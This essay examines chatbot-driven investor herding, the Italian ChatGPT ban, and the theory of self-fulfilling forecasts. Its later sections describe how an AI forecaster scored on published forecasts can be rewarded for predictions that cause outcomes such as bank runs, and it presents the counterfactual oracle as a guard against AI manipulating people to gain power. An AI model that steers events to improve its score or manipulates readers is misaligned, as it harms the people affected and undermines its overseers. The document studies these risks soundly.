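The most direct way to measure herding is to compare purchases with sales. If small investors make 40 purchases and 25 sales of a share, the difference is 15 trades, or 23% of the total. If ChatGPT causes herding, this imbalance should shrink when ChatGPT is down.

Xiaoxue He found no significant change in the trading imbalance during ChatGPT outages, though the estimate was a slight increase. The evidence that ChatGPT aligns investors comes from less direct measures.

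| Measure | ChatGPT available | During outages |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsidedness of small investors' trades | | No significant change |
| Swings between net buying and net selling | | Larger |
| Price movement within an industry that one common pattern explains | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| Price movement across the market that one common pattern explains | 17.0% | 11.4% |

The last two rows come from principal component analysis, which finds the single pattern of rises and falls that best fits many shares at once and measures how much of their total movement that pattern explains. If all shares moved in lockstep, the figure would be 100%. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer" that leads investors to similar views about many companies at once.

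That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Share prices respond to everyone's trades and to economy-wide news, not just to small investors' opinions. During the outages, volatility from market-wide movements was 27.5% lower than usual, while company-specific volatility was 12.1% lower. When the whole market is quiet, shared movements account for less of the change in share prices, whether or not ChatGPT is working.

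A 5.6% drop in small investors' trading also seems too small to remove more than a quarter of market-wide volatility. With only 21 outages, a few afternoons that happened to be calm could account for much of the difference. Xiaoxue He found that the drop in small investors' trading remained after excluding four outages that coincided with the release of inflation figures or US central bank minutes, and ran similar checks on the later results. These checks rule out only some of the reasons the outage days might have been unusual.

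The larger swings between buying and selling may be partly due to chance. The balance between the two varies more when there are fewer trades, just as ten coin tosses are more likely than a thousand to come out lopsided. If trades were independent, a 6.3% drop in their number would make the random swings about 3% larger.

A better test applies principal component analysis to the balance of small investors' purchases and sales instead of to prices. These balances moved together more within industries when ChatGPT was available, but the difference across the whole market was not significant. The study therefore gives some evidence that ChatGPT leads small investors to trade similar companies in similar ways, but not that it leads them to rush in the same direction across the whole market.

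In research on the period after ChatGPT's release, Aghbabali, Chung and Huh (2025) found clearer signs of herding. Investors increasingly traded in the same direction, as Aghbabali wrote in CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026). The researchers scored companies by how much useful insight a chatbot could give a non-expert from their financial filings. Companies with long, detailed filings tended to score highly, and ChatGPT should have affected trading in their shares most.

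Small investors' trades became more lopsided after ChatGPT's release, according to UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*. This is the direct sign of herding that Xiaoxue He did not find. ChatGPT also influenced trading more after good news than after bad news, perhaps because people react to bad news before they analyze it. However, comparing trades over months leaves more room for other explanations than studying an outage does, because interest rates, popular shares and trading apps all change in that time.

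Chatbots may also repeat views that investors already hold. Professor Wu, who studied the questions investors ask an AI platform, told CUHK Business School that generative AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment" and does not influence trading independently. Wu added that users who trust the answers might still act on them and push up the price. If a chatbot mostly repeats popular opinion, users can still find the same view in the news or on social media when it refuses to answer.

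### Information and overreaction

Markets were calmer during outages. Xiaoxue He found that price impact, or how far a trade moves the price, was 15% smaller and that volatility within five-minute intervals was about 9% lower. Cheng and colleagues also found lower short-run price impact and less variation in returns, but they explain these changes differently.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the calmer market to fewer people trading on good information. ChatGPT helps people understand a company's results quickly, and those who understand them first move the price by trading. Xiaoxue He thinks small investors with ChatGPT overreact together to the same signals. Without it, they were more inclined to buy shares that had fallen overnight and sell shares that had risen, which makes it easier for other people to trade.

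Later price movements can help decide between these explanations. The price should stay where trades push it if those trades reflect real information, and drift back if investors are overreacting.

Xiaoxue He found that when ChatGPT was working, prices continued to fall for about 15 minutes after heavy selling by small investors, then recovered over the next three to five days. This reversal was weaker when the selling took place during an outage. On the main measure, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant when the study excluded selling that other causes could explain.

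The March version of the paper reports that outages made no significant difference to what happened after people bought. But a table in the author's June slides shows that heavy buying during an outage was followed by significantly lower returns over three days than similar buying at normal times. If that result is right, small investors chose their purchases better with ChatGPT than without it, even if they sold too hastily.

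In a 2024 working paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run, meaning that prices better reflect what companies are worth. Because a two-hour outage can't show a long-run effect by itself, they used the drop in each company's trading during outages to estimate how much its investors relied on ChatGPT, then looked at how informative its share price was. This is weaker evidence than the drop in trading itself, because companies whose investors use ChatGPT heavily may differ from others in other ways.

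Both explanations could be right for different investors. Professionals, whose trading fell most in the study by Cheng and colleagues, may use ChatGPT to read company reports faster, while small investors may use it in ways that lead them to overreact. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% more a year than those that did not, while other kinds of funds gained nothing from it.

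They could also be right for different companies. Outages reduced trading most in companies with fresh news for ChatGPT to explain. The signs of overreaction were weaker for companies with many recent events. A developer that wanted to reduce herding without losing much information might therefore refuse to forecast prices for companies with little news but still answer questions about companies that had just published results. The evidence doesn't cover the least traded shares, though, because Xiaoxue He left out any with fewer than 500 retail trades a day.

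### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The March 20 outage also had consequences in Italy. OpenAI had discovered a security flaw that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority then ruled that the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. On March 31, OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

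*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies that were more and less exposed to the technology, using similar companies elsewhere in Europe as a control. The more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse during the ban. Small and new companies suffered most, while the Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

This apparently large effect of removing a chatbot has little to do with reflexivity. Exposure here means how much of a company's work ChatGPT could do or speed up, not how many investors ask ChatGPT about its shares. Investors sold shares in these companies because the ban seemed likely to hurt their business. People outside Italy could still ask ChatGPT whether to buy the shares.

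Lost work during the ban can't explain the whole 9% either. Suppose a company is worth 15 times its annual profit. If it earned nothing for four weeks, it would lose about 7.7% of a year's profit, or 0.5% of its value. Investors may have expected a longer ban or stricter regulation of AI. That would fit the finding that the shares did not clearly recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

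The ban also made information about Italian companies worse. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italian analysts issued relatively fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The drop in the number of forecasts was larger among analysts who, judging by their earlier reports, seemed to have used AI.

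Bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which people can buy and sell a share, widened during the Italian ban but narrowed during the American outages. The difference may depend on who lost access. An outage cuts everyone off from ChatGPT for an hour or two, so dealers have less reason to fear that someone else understands the news better. The Italian ban cut off local investors for a month while foreigners kept access, which left some traders better informed than others. A refusal that affects only some users, such as those without a paid account or a second chatbot, could create a similar imbalance.

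ChatGPT may have been helping some Italians diversify their investments. Even-Tov and colleagues (2025), whose work Xiaoxue He summarizes, found that people's investments became more likely to rise and fall together during Italy's ChatGPT ban. Their portfolios also became more volatile, with no improvement in risk-adjusted returns. This is a drawback of removing financial answers altogether, and it fits the finding by Choukhmane and colleagues that chatbots mostly recommend diversified funds to ordinary savers.

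### How Italians got around the ban

Some Italians looked for ways to keep using ChatGPT. The easiest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from other European Union countries to estimate how many Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. On April 3, the first working day of the ban, Google's 0-to-100 index of interest in VPNs was 52 points higher than this estimate. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week.

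The researchers also counted users of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Ordinary use barely changed, but about 9% more Italians than expected connected through Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to block. The increase lasted all week and is evidence of what people did, in addition to what they searched for.

These figures are the most direct evidence of displacement from any of the ChatGPT interruptions, but they don't give a displacement rate. Google's index measures interest relative to other searches, so the 52 points can't be converted into the share of ChatGPT's Italian users who looked for a VPN. Few people use Tor bridges, and nobody counted how many Italians reached ChatGPT with a VPN.

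The same paper reported that, for the first two working days, the ban halved the daily chance that programmers at companies and other organizations would release new software, from about 2.4% to 1.2%. Its authors thought programmers had lost time looking for ways around the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper and used data on more than 36,000 programmers instead of about 8,000. It found no significant change in overall output, and less experienced programmers produced slightly more without ChatGPT. Both versions found an increase in attempts to get around the ban.

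Not everyone could take these routes, because many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers. Bertomeu and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text to show that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. Professionals on company networks therefore seem to have gone without ChatGPT more often than people at home. Voters are more like the people at home, since they usually ask about elections in their own time and on their own phones.

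Italians who used a VPN also returned to the same chatbot, so they didn't get a less careful source. A VPN would not get around a refusal that applies in every country, so refused users would have to use another source. Italians had fewer substitutes in 2023 than users have now. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard among the tools that remained available, but according to Bertomeu and colleagues, Bard did not launch in Europe until July.

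### How many users find a substitute in an hour

Trading would probably not have dropped if every investor had switched to another AI tool as soon as ChatGPT failed, so the size of the drop gives a rough limit on how many switched. eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) reports that 19% of 11,000 small investors in 13 countries used AI to choose or change their investments, up from 13% a year earlier.

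If the 13% who used AI in 2024 also accounted for 13% of small investors' trading, a 5.6% drop in the total means that about 43% of AI users' trading stopped. At most 57% of them can have found a substitute and traded as usual, and some of the trading that continued probably didn't need AI. Other surveys that Xiaoxue He cites put AI use above 40%. If AI users accounted for 40% of trading, the limit rises to 86%. The 60% displacement rate in the betting-market arithmetic is therefore possible but unproven.

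More recent evidence also suggests that people don't switch immediately. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied people who write automatic trading programs for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, using records of AI outages from 2025 and 2026, when programmers had many AI tools to choose from. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer of these programmers than usual released a new program. Releases recovered by the third day. The records don't show whether programmers switched to another AI service. Some may have, but too few to prevent the drop.

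The programs already running traded as usual while ChatGPT was unavailable, because they don't need an AI model for each trade. Similarly, if people had already used a chatbot's forecast to write a trading program or set up a monthly investment, the chatbot's refusal to repeat the forecast would not stop those trades.

### An outage and a refusal

People have much longer to find a substitute under a permanent refusal than during an outage. They may wait if a chatbot fails for an hour, but if it refuses every time, they will either stop asking or find another source. Any reduction in herding during an outage is therefore likely to be larger than a lasting refusal would achieve, unless most people stop asking.

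A refusal also takes away much less than an outage. A chatbot that declines to predict a share price can still summarize the company's results, list analysts' price targets and explain why the shares fell that morning. The 30-minute delay before trading dropped suggests that investors valued this kind of help. If herding comes from millions of people reading similar summaries, refusing only the forecast would preserve the useful information but also leave most of the herding.

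Investors who use a search engine in place of a chatbot may behave differently even if they find the same facts. *The Double-Edged Mind* describes an experiment in which 374 people made investment decisions with a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source. Those with a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested than those with a search engine. Sending investors to a search engine could therefore keep some out of the market, which would reduce the number who act on a forecast but also the number who save in shares.

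If an AI tool refused to answer, whether its users herded would depend on whether they turned to different alternatives or all moved to the same one. Cheng told Lee that if most investors relied on one AI tool, there would "only be one voice in the market", and everyone could be wrong at the same time. Large financial institutions usually have several tools, so losing one matters less to them.

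## Withholding and randomizing forecasts in theory

A developer could show a forecast to only some users, or randomly vary which forecast each user sees, whereas an outage takes a chatbot's help away from everyone at once. The mathematics behind these ideas began with the older question of whether anyone can correctly forecast the behavior of people who will read the forecast.

### Forecasts that stay correct after people react

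The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people who read a forecast can act in ways that make it wrong. But two papers from 1954 showed that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast would remain correct after it was published and people reacted to it. Herbert Simon's paper covered election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* covered market prices.

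Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reduces the argument to the equation p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the outcome and R is the reaction rule. A forecast is correct if p equals P. Such a forecast exists if R is bounded, so that the outcome stays within fixed limits, and continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

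In the first section's example, the baseline is 52% and the outcome moves by a tenth of the forecast's distance from 50%. A published forecast of 0% would produce an outcome of 47%, so it would be too low. A forecast of 100% would produce 57%, so it would be too high. Somewhere in between, forecasts stop being too low and start being too high. Because the outcome never jumps, there must be a number at which forecast and outcome are equal, and here it is about 52.2%. (Votes are whole numbers, so real outcomes do move in steps, but in a large electorate the steps are tiny.)

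The proof gives no method for finding this number. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. For elections, getting R wrong may cause only a small error. A company that thought the response favored the leader by a tenth, when it went against the leader by a tenth, would publish 52.2% and see a result of about 51.8%, a much smaller error than is ordinary in polling.

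Belief in a forecast matters more when people want to do whatever everyone else is doing. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers", and calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits", such as drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. If they fully believe a forecast that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if nobody could have predicted the failure in private. When nearly everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility, which might not be much of an obstacle for a chatbot that millions of investors trust.

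Grunberg and Modigliani's result also has limits in markets. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

### When the response jumps

If voters' behavior changes abruptly when a forecast crosses some threshold, it can be impossible to publish a correct forecast. Suppose a candidate has baseline support of 51%. If the published forecast is above 50%, complacent supporters stay home and the candidate gets 49%, so the forecast is too high. If it is 50% or lower, all supporters vote and the candidate gets 51%, so the forecast is too low.

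Real voters would probably become complacent at different forecasts, which would smooth out the jump and make a correct forecast possible again. For example, if the 2-point loss built up gradually as the forecast rose from 50% to 52%, a forecast of 50.5% would produce a result of 50.5%.

But a chatbot can create a jump by the way it answers. If it only names a winner, it has two possible forecasts, and in this example both are wrong because whichever candidate it names loses. A chatbot that gives a vote share can choose from many more forecasts, including the correct one if the voters' response is gradual. This is a reason to prefer vote shares over names, apart from how readers interpret uncertainty.

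### What randomization adds

Randomization entered the theory as a way to keep a forecaster calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's predictions match actual frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treated forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who tries to spoil the forecaster's calibration. Nature can defeat a forecaster who cannot randomize, for example by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. A forecaster who can randomize can bring the forecasts as close to the actual frequencies as desired.

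The forecaster chooses the probability of giving each possible forecast so that today's error will tend to offset past errors. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, observe that this doesn't involve predicting rain, and suggest "backcasting" as a better name. A calibrated record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows much about the next event.

Randomizing works in this game because Nature knows the odds but not the forecast the forecaster draws. Voters and investors, however, read the forecast before they act, which can destroy the guarantee. Foster and Hart restore it by relaxing the definition of calibration so that nearby forecasts, such as 69.9% and 70%, are judged together instead of separately. The forecaster then doesn't need to randomize and stays calibrated even if everyone sees the forecast first, a property they call leakiness.

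Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) applies similar ideas to forecasts that change the outcome. In one example, an event is 1 percentage point more likely than the published chance if that chance is 50% or lower, and 1 point less likely if it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. If a forecaster publishes 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half, the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% of the time after the second, so the average forecast and the average frequency are both 50.05%.

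Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find a randomized rule of this kind, however abruptly people respond. The forecaster makes predictions over many rounds, correcting for past errors, and then draws at random from the prediction rules used in those rounds. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Someone forecasting share prices can complete new rounds every day, while someone forecasting presidential elections gets one round every four years.

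This kind of randomization does not make a forecast less influential. In the election with complacent voters, a forecaster could publish 51% half the time and 49% the other half. The average forecast and the average result would both be 50%, but every forecast would be wrong about the winner. The 51% forecast would also make the candidate lose an election she would have won if nobody had read it.

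### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Performative prediction, the mathematical study of predictions that change the data they are meant to predict, extends the reaction rule from one number to a whole model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper's central tool is the distribution map, which gives, for each model a company might release, the data that people would then produce.

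A model is stable if no other model would predict better on the data that the first one produced. It is optimal if it scores best when each model is tested on the data that model would produce. A coin-toss example in the paper shows that the stable and optimal models can differ. For an election example, suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, and each point by which the published chance exceeds 50% raises the true chance by 0.1 points.

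| Forecast | Published chance | True chance after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The optimal forecast exaggerates, but it scores slightly better than an accurate one because publishing it makes the race more lopsided and so easier to predict. A developer that trained a forecaster to score well on published forecasts would reward this exaggeration. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an Alignment Forum post, reaches the same conclusion about an AI system whose answers can influence the world. Scoring only answers that nobody read would remove the incentive.

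The gap can be much wider than in this table. In Perdomo's example with the 1-point jump, the randomized forecast near 50% is calibrated but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst available. Publishing 0% or 100% makes the event almost never or almost always happen, so the most accurate forecaster, with an error of 0.01, would be one that decided the outcome.

### When retraining settles down

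Companies usually deal with changed data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the sensitivity of the data is less than the strong convexity of the loss divided by its smoothness.

The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Sensitivity measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. Strong convexity measures how steeply the penalty curves upward around the best model, and smoothness is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. For squared error, the ratio of the two is 1, so with the linear reaction rule the condition is that a × r, the response strength times the reach, lies between −1 and 1.

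If a × r is 0.1 and a forecaster first publishes the baseline of 52%, the result is 52.2%. Publishing 52.2% next time produces 52.22%, and each later correction is a tenth of the one before. If a × r were −1.2, the results would be 49.6%, then 52.5%, then 49.0%, swinging further each time. A forecast of 50.9% would have been correct. If the response changes suddenly at a threshold, retraining can alternate forever between two wrong forecasts.

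Elections are too rare for anyone to retrain on many results from the same race, but a forecaster who updates weekly during a campaign faces a similar loop, using voting intentions instead of results. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, describes extensions of these results, including one in which people lose trust after inaccurate predictions and so react less. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the study of stability to language models that companies retrain, but notes that the standard convergence results still require low sensitivity. The responses that earlier sections assumed for elections are well within that limit, but the response of a thinly traded share to a popular chatbot's recommendation might exceed it.

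Because a correct forecast can still move votes, retraining solves the company's accuracy problem without reducing its effect on the election.

### One provider's power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far one firm can change people's behavior. For each action the firm could take, such as releasing a different model, they compare what each person does now with what that person would do afterwards, and average the differences. The firm's performative power is the largest average that any of its possible actions would produce:

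P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) describes person u's behavior now, and z_f(u) describes it after action f.

Suppose the most influential forecast a chatbot could give would change the decisions of 5 in every 1,000 voters. If the distance is 1 for a changed decision and 0 otherwise, the company's power is 0.005. If three of those five voters moved towards one candidate and two towards the other, the net gain would be one vote in 1,000, but the power would still be 0.005 because the measure includes changes that cancel out.

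It also counts what a firm could do, even if the firm doesn't do it. A company that refuses to forecast elections keeps its power if it can start answering later. A commitment that rules out some answers would reduce that power if the company couldn't easily reverse the commitment.

In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. A chatbot could similarly tell one candidate's supporters that the race is safe and the other candidate's supporters that every vote counts. Competition reduces power in the model, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can end up with none. But the people in the model want a favorable decision, such as a loan, and go to whichever firm has the easier standard. Voters don't choose a chatbot for how little it will influence them, so competition between chatbots probably reduces each company's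 power mainly by reducing the number of voters it reaches.

The study also considers a market in which people divide evenly among firms. With seven firms, each would have a seventh of a monopoly's power, but all seven acting together would have all of it. When every chatbot repeats the same betting-market price, the companies have a similar combined power without any agreement between them, and whoever can move the price holds part of that power.

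Hardt and colleagues suggest estimating a minimum for a firm's power from existing data on how people's choices change when a platform swaps the first and second items on a page. A developer could likewise compare users who see a forecast at the start of an answer with users who see a list of polls there. The method assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect anyone else. That is roughly true of the decision to vote but false for share prices, because each purchase changes the price for other people.

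### Withholding from some readers

If a developer withholds a forecast from a random share q of the people who would have seen it, the forecast's reach falls by that share, and so does its effect if there is no displacement. Withholding it from a quarter of readers would cut the first section's shift of 0.22 points to about 0.17.

If a share d of the excluded readers find a substitute forecast S, the shift becomes:

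shift = a × r × [(1 − q) × (F − 50) + q × d × (S − 50)]

With an accurate forecast of 52.2%, a substitute of 58%, a displacement rate of 60% and half the readers excluded, the shift is 0.35 points, midway between 0.22 points for answering everyone and 0.48 points for refusing everyone. Partial withholding starts to backfire at the same displacement rate as a complete refusal. Above that rate, excluding fewer readers makes the increase in the shift smaller but does not prevent it.

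Limiting the audience for a financial forecast may also weaken the response of those who see it. Many investors want to buy what others will buy, and a forecast that everyone has read is a good guide to that, even if it is a poor guide to a company's value. An investor who knows that only a tenth of the market has seen a forecast has less reason to expect others to follow it.

Economists have studied this problem in central banks' announcements. According to Cornand and Heinemann's *Can central banks talk too much*, Morris and Shin argued in 2002 that banks should withhold some information or deliberately make it less precise. In *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (2008), Cornand and Heinemann instead concluded from their own model that a bank should always be as precise as it can but, under certain conditions, should inform only some people. Withholding the information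 from everyone was never the best policy in their model.

Baeriswyl and Cornand (2014), in *Reducing Overreaction to Central Banks' Disclosures*, found that in theory a central bank could reduce overreaction equally well by giving information to only some people or by giving everyone ambiguous information. Both methods worked in their laboratory experiment, though less well than the theory predicted. Central banks' audiences are mostly professionals, and it is much less certain whether ordinary chatbot users would pay any attention to how many others had seen a forecast.

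### Adding noise to each answer

Instead of withholding forecasts, a developer could add a random error to each user's forecast. Suppose the errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points. Across a million users, the average error has a standard deviation of 10 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.01 points. If the vote responds linearly to forecasts and a × r is 0.1, that changes the vote by about 0.001 points. However, with a true forecast of 52%, about 42% of users would read that the trailing candidate was ahead.

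The response may not be linear, in which case noise can help or do harm. The table uses a 52% forecast and the same 10-point noise, and assumes that readers don't know about the noise. The turnout row uses the estimate from the voting game described earlier, 0.13 points for each point of vote share away from 50%, though that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

| How readers react | Everyone sees 52% | Each reader sees 52% plus noise |
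|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the lead | The vote shifts by 0.2 points | The vote shifts by 0.2 points |
| Only to who is ahead | The vote shifts by 0.2 points | The vote shifts by about 0.03 points |
| By staying home when the race looks safe | Readers' turnout falls by about 0.3 points | Readers' turnout falls by about 1.1 points |

Noise weakens a pure bandwagon effect because 58% of readers see one candidate ahead and 42% see the other, so their reactions mostly cancel. It makes complacency worse because it moves the typical forecast from 2 points away from 50% to about 8. A developer would need to know which reaction is stronger before adding noise, and the experiments on turnout and bandwagon effects don't establish this.

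Readers who know that a chatbot adds noise to its forecasts should give those forecasts less weight. Suppose a reader's own guess about the vote is typically wrong by 5 points and the chatbot's forecast by 4. The best combination of the two gives the forecast 61% of the weight. If the chatbot adds noise of 10 points and the reader knows it, the best weight falls to 18%, so the forecast changes the reader's belief about 70% less. This reduces the effect on the vote only by making the forecast less useful. A developer could get much the same result by publishing a vaguer forecast, without giving anyone a number it knows to be wrong. Readers who find the noisy forecast useless may also look for another one, so displacement would again be a problem.

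The worst option is to give everyone a forecast with the same random error. The error doesn't average out across users, so noise of 10 points moves the vote up or down by about 1 point. A candidate with baseline support of 50.5% would win if nobody published a forecast, but would lose about 29% of the time because of the random error. A company could do this by accident if it stored one answer to a common question and showed it to every user. For a close race, generating an independent answer for each user is safer if the model's errors vary between attempts.

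Chatbots' answers already vary because language models choose their words partly at random. That variation doesn't show that a developer is trying to limit the effect of its forecasts, and the answers won't necessarily average out to an accurate number. The companies' published election policies for 2026 contain no specific instructions for forecasts, so they don't commit any company to randomizing them.

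### Recommendations that can be spread

Randomization is more useful for investment recommendations than for election forecasts, because recommendations to buy shares can affect many companies, while every forecast about a presidential race affects the same vote count.

Suppose 100,000 people each invest $1,000 in whatever stock a chatbot recommends. If it recommends one company worth $1 billion to everyone, they spend $100 million, or 10% of the company's value. If it instead picks at random from 50 such companies for each user, each company receives about $2 million, or 0.2% of its value, and chance typically changes that amount by only about $44,000. Each company's price then rises a fiftieth as much as the single company's would have if price changes are proportional to spending, or about a seventh as much if they grow with the square root of spending.

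Whether users lose anything depends on how good the chatbot's favorite pick was. Carlin and colleagues found no statistically significant abnormal returns in chatbots' stock portfolios, so spreading users across 50 reasonable stocks instead of directing them all to one favorite might cost them little on average. But each user would still own only one stock, which is a risky way to save.

The developer can avoid that risk by recommending all 50 companies to everyone. Each company still receives $2 million, and every user gets the same diversified portfolio, so nobody does worse than anyone else by chance. A fund that holds companies in proportion to their value spreads the money more evenly relative to company size. The benefit comes from spreading the money, and randomization is only one way to do that. It is mainly worth considering for people who insist on buying shares in only one company.

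The money has to be spread across industries as well as companies. If all 50 companies are chipmakers, the industry still receives the whole $100 million. The outage evidence suggested that ChatGPT leads small investors to trade similar companies in similar ways, so concentration in one industry is probably a more realistic danger than concentration in one company.

### Honesty, fairness and repeated questions

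Adding noise means giving people numbers that the developer doesn't believe. A general notice that forecasts include random errors makes the practice more honest, but a user who reads "44%" still gets a worse answer than the developer could have given. Withholding is easier to defend because every forecast that users see is sincere. The developer can also tell excluded users that it has a forecast and isn't showing it, though knowing that an answer exists may give them more reason to look for it.

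Randomization is less of a problem if the adjustment only needs to be tiny. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes work by Kakade and Foster in which rounding a forecast up or down at random is enough for calibration. Few people would call it dishonest to round 52.2% to 52% for some readers and 53% for others, but rounding this small would have almost no effect on how people vote.

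Withholding forecasts from some users treats them unequally, even if everyone has the same chance of getting an answer. Voters who are refused a forecast lose some information, but their votes still count the same. In a market, people who see a good forecast can profit by trading with those who don't. Italy's ChatGPT ban may have created a similar imbalance between local and foreign investors. A developer could rotate the excluded group from one question to the next, but someone who asks about only one race or stock gets no benefit from being included later.

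Users can also defeat randomization by asking again. If a chatbot answers each request with a probability of one half, 87.5% of people who ask three times will get a forecast. If everyone asks three times, reach in the first section's example rises from the intended 0.25 to about 0.44, close to the original 0.5. If the chatbot instead adds noise of 10 points to its forecasts, the average of 25 answers is typically within about 2 points of the true forecast, and the average of 100 is within about 1. Few voters would ask 100 times, but a journalist or a betting firm could write a program to do it and publish the average.

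A developer can stop users from averaging repeated answers on one account by choosing each answer at random once and reusing it whenever the question is repeated on that account. People with several accounts could still average the answers, and so could a website that collected them from its readers. Withholding is easier to defeat, because one person who has seen the forecast can post it for everyone else.

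## Scoring a forecaster only on answers nobody read

Withholding forecasts at random limits their reach, and it can also remove the reward for exaggeration that arises when a developer scores a forecaster on published forecasts. In one proposal, called the counterfactual oracle, the developer scores a question-answering AI only on answers that nobody could read.

### What an ordinary score rewards

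Developers can train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its real estimate. Squared error is one example. Most research on these rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) would match the actual chance of a run if the newspaper published them. The table gives squared errors, where lower is better, calculated with the paper's formula for how readers react.

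| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain, because the announcement makes a run very likely, and very likely events are easy to predict. It can do this without wanting to harm the bank. A forecast of 10% would have been accurate and would probably have spared the bank, but would have scored worse.

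Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, fails in some situations, even when only one forecast would come true. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was typically off by the equivalent of moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

A different scoring rule can bring the error close to zero if there are only two outcomes and the strength of readers' reactions has a known limit. But the rule has to penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one-half. If several different forecasts would each come true, the rule would still favor either the highest or the lowest, regardless of the effect on the bank's depositors.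 With three or more outcomes, such as a race with several strong candidates, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error close to zero.

In a discussion of this result, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one participant suggests that the danger is probably smaller when only one forecast can come true. This is the case for the election in the first section. Its forecaster could still exaggerate but, unlike the bank's forecaster, could not choose between two very different results.

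The argument also assumes that the forecaster can predict readers' reactions and accounts for them. A model trained only on past events has had no chance to influence them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways such a model might still learn to influence events. For example, it might search for the answer with the best expected score, or competition between companies might favor forecasters whose predictions help bring about the predicted events. These are possibilities, and Hudson's experiments use a small artificial environment, not a public chatbot.

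### How hidden answers remove the reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle because they worried that a very capable AI could use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more power. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that a computer can check later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The system writes its answer.
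3. A random draw, which the system cannot predict, decides whether anyone will see the answer.
4. Usually people will see it. The system gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do they read the answer.
5. Occasionally nobody sees it. A program stores the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the system on how close it came.

Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. If the system answers "100%" and the answer stays hidden, the chance of a run is still 20%, and the average squared error is 0.8. If people read the answer, it may cause a run, but that doesn't improve the system's score. An answer of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16 when hidden, so the system scores best by giving that answer every time.

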